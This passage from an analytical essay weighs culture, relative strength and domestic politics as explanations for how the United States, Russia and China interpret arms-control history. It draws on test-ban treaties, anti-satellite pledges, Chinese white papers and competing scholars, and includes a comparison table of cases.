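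In April 2022 Joe Biden's administration promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, and asked other countries to promise the same. The United States had already tested such missiles itself, most recently in 2008, so a Chinese reader might well have thought of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. That December the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with China and Russia voting against. Each side therefore favoured limits on what the other valued more.

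Culture may still have some influence. American officials object that the draft treaty has no verification system, an objection they would raise in any other field. The draft also resembles the declarations that Beijing likes. Domestic politics explains why Biden offered a rule and Bush didn't, but it can't explain why both rejected the treaty.

### One history, two conclusions

In each country, writers who disagree can cite the same events. In America, Taylor Fravel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Norwegian scholars Hiim and Trøan argue that China expanded its arsenal because it feared American nuclear strategy, and that American restraint might lead to Chinese restraint. The American Spectator's *The Arms Controllers Are Back* replies that arms controllers made the same argument about the Soviet Union in the 1970s and 1980s, when they wanted a nuclear freeze and a no-first-use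 pledge: "It didn't work then, and it won't work now." But Washington adopted neither proposal, so Fravel's side could say that nobody has tried them.

In Russia, the clearest disagreement is between Sergei Karaganov and Alexei Arbatov. When Karaganov called in 2023 for a lower nuclear threshold, Arbatov and two colleagues replied in the newspaper Kommersant that nuclear war was a bad way to solve problems. Both sides can cite the Cuban missile crisis. Karaganov's side can argue that terror made leaders careful, while Arbatov's side can argue that the world was lucky and that the agreements that followed made it safer.

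The Chinese pair is Tong Zhao and Hu Xijin, who edited the Global Times. In May 2020 Hu called for China to have 1,000 nuclear warheads, because he thought only strength would make Washington accept peaceful coexistence. A few months earlier, Zhao (2020) had argued in *Opportunities for Nuclear Arms Control Engagement With China* that China had benefited from American-Russian arms control without contributing to it. He wrote that China had unwittingly helped to end the INF Treaty by ignoring Russian complaints about its missiles, and that the treaty's end left China with a larger security problem. Hu could cite the same treaty as evidence that China was wise to build missiles while Russia and the United States could not.

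These disagreements don't prove that domestic politics produces the readings, because a country may contain several strategic cultures. Johnston (2023), in *Caveat Emptor*, finds at least three sets of ideas in China: a militant one with Maoist and Leninist roots, ordinary power politics, and a liberal one that expects trade and institutions to restrain conflict. He also warns against "maximum difference imaging", the opposite of mirror-imaging. His example is Henry Kissinger's use of the board game *weiqi*, or Go, to explain Chinese strategy.

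People who change their minds when they change jobs are better evidence that politics, rather than culture, explains the different readings. Paul Nitze campaigned against SALT II in 1979, when he was out of government. In 1982, as Reagan's negotiator, he sketched a compromise on missiles in Europe that conceded more than the White House would accept.

### Do leaders believe it?

A leader may also use a reading of history to defend a position he holds for other reasons. The best way to tell whether he is doing this is to compare his public arguments with his private ones. Politburo records show that Soviet leaders worried about the Strategic Defense Initiative among themselves, so their public complaints were not just propaganda. The Chinese records on the 1996 decision are closed. Even private papers can mislead, because officials also have to persuade each other.

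Another test is whether a government keeps to its argument once the argument becomes inconvenient. In 1982 China said that if the superpowers halved their arsenals and stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, it would stop too and join talks on further cuts. Gallagher thinks the superpowers had essentially met these conditions by 1996. China stopped testing that year but did not join any talks on cuts. American and Russian stockpiles have fallen from more than 50,000 warheads in 1982 to about 8,000, and Beijing's 2025 white paper still does not name a level at which China would join talks.

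A sceptic would say that China changed the target once its rivals had reached it. A Chinese diplomat could answer that those rivals never stopped improving their weapons, which is true. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* observes that China tries hard in the white paper to reconcile its growing arsenal with its claim to be responsible. Outsiders could judge Beijing's sincerity more easily if it named a new target figure.

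American objections to the test ban deserve the same treatment. The treaty's monitoring network has detected all six North Korean tests, including a 2006 explosion of less than a kiloton, but most Republican senators still oppose the treaty. They can correctly point out that even smaller explosions might escape detection.

A convenient argument can also become a sincere belief over time. An argument that diplomats invent for one negotiation may enter the textbooks, and officers who read it there twenty years later have no reason to think it was ever a tactic.

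### Which explanation fits which case

| Case | Lasting culture | Relative strength | Domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| China rejects the 1963 test ban | Possible | Good fit | Little evidence |
| Henry Jackson demands equal ceilings, 1972 | Weak | Good fit: the Soviet Union had more launchers | Some effect |
| Soviet Union accepts inspectors, 1986-87 | Weak | Partial: economic decline | Best fit |
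| China signs the comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Weak, unless China thought others had adopted its ideas | Weak | Unknown |
| US Senate rejects the same ban, 1999 | Partial: distrust of weak verification | Weak | Best fit |
| United States refuses a space treaty | Partial | Best fit | Explains the tone only |

Culture and strength are hardest to separate in China's case, because China has been behind the United States throughout its nuclear programme's history. If weakness shaped China's arms control tradition, as Wu argues, then its culture is partly a result of its past position. Gallagher calls the choice between national interest and unique culture a false dichotomy, because leaders pursue their interests according to their own ideas of how security works.

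China's current nuclear build-up may eventually show whether culture or strength better explains its secrecy. If strength matters more, the secrecy should ease as the arsenal becomes safer from attack. The early signs are mixed. China gave several governments advance notice when it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but it still won't say how many warheads it has.

A quicker test is to compare one country's attitudes to different technologies, since its position varies between them but its culture doesn't. Russia has accepted equal ceilings on long-range nuclear weapons, where it is America's equal, but wants any new agreement to cover the newer technologies in which it is behind. China wants the largest nuclear arsenals to shrink first, yet Chinese experts defend open AI models, an area where Chinese companies do well. These few cases favour relative strength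 over culture as the explanation, though it would be easy to choose others that don't.

Whether culture or position explains the different readings affects what a negotiator should change. If culture is the obstacle, different wording might help. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the usual Chinese translation of "deterrence", *weishe*, also suggests coercion. An American who promises to strengthen deterrence may therefore sound as if he is threatening coercion, a problem that a careful interpreter can reduce with little effort. If China objects because it is behind in AI, a better translation of "compute cap" will not help, and Washington would have to offer different terms, such as a lower cap for itself or access to chips.

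Some demands involve both culture and position. Wu wants the United States to accept that it and China are mutually vulnerable. Saying so would take only a sentence, but American presidents have avoided it, partly because Japan might then doubt their promise to defend it. The statement would also be hard to reconcile with building a missile shield against China.
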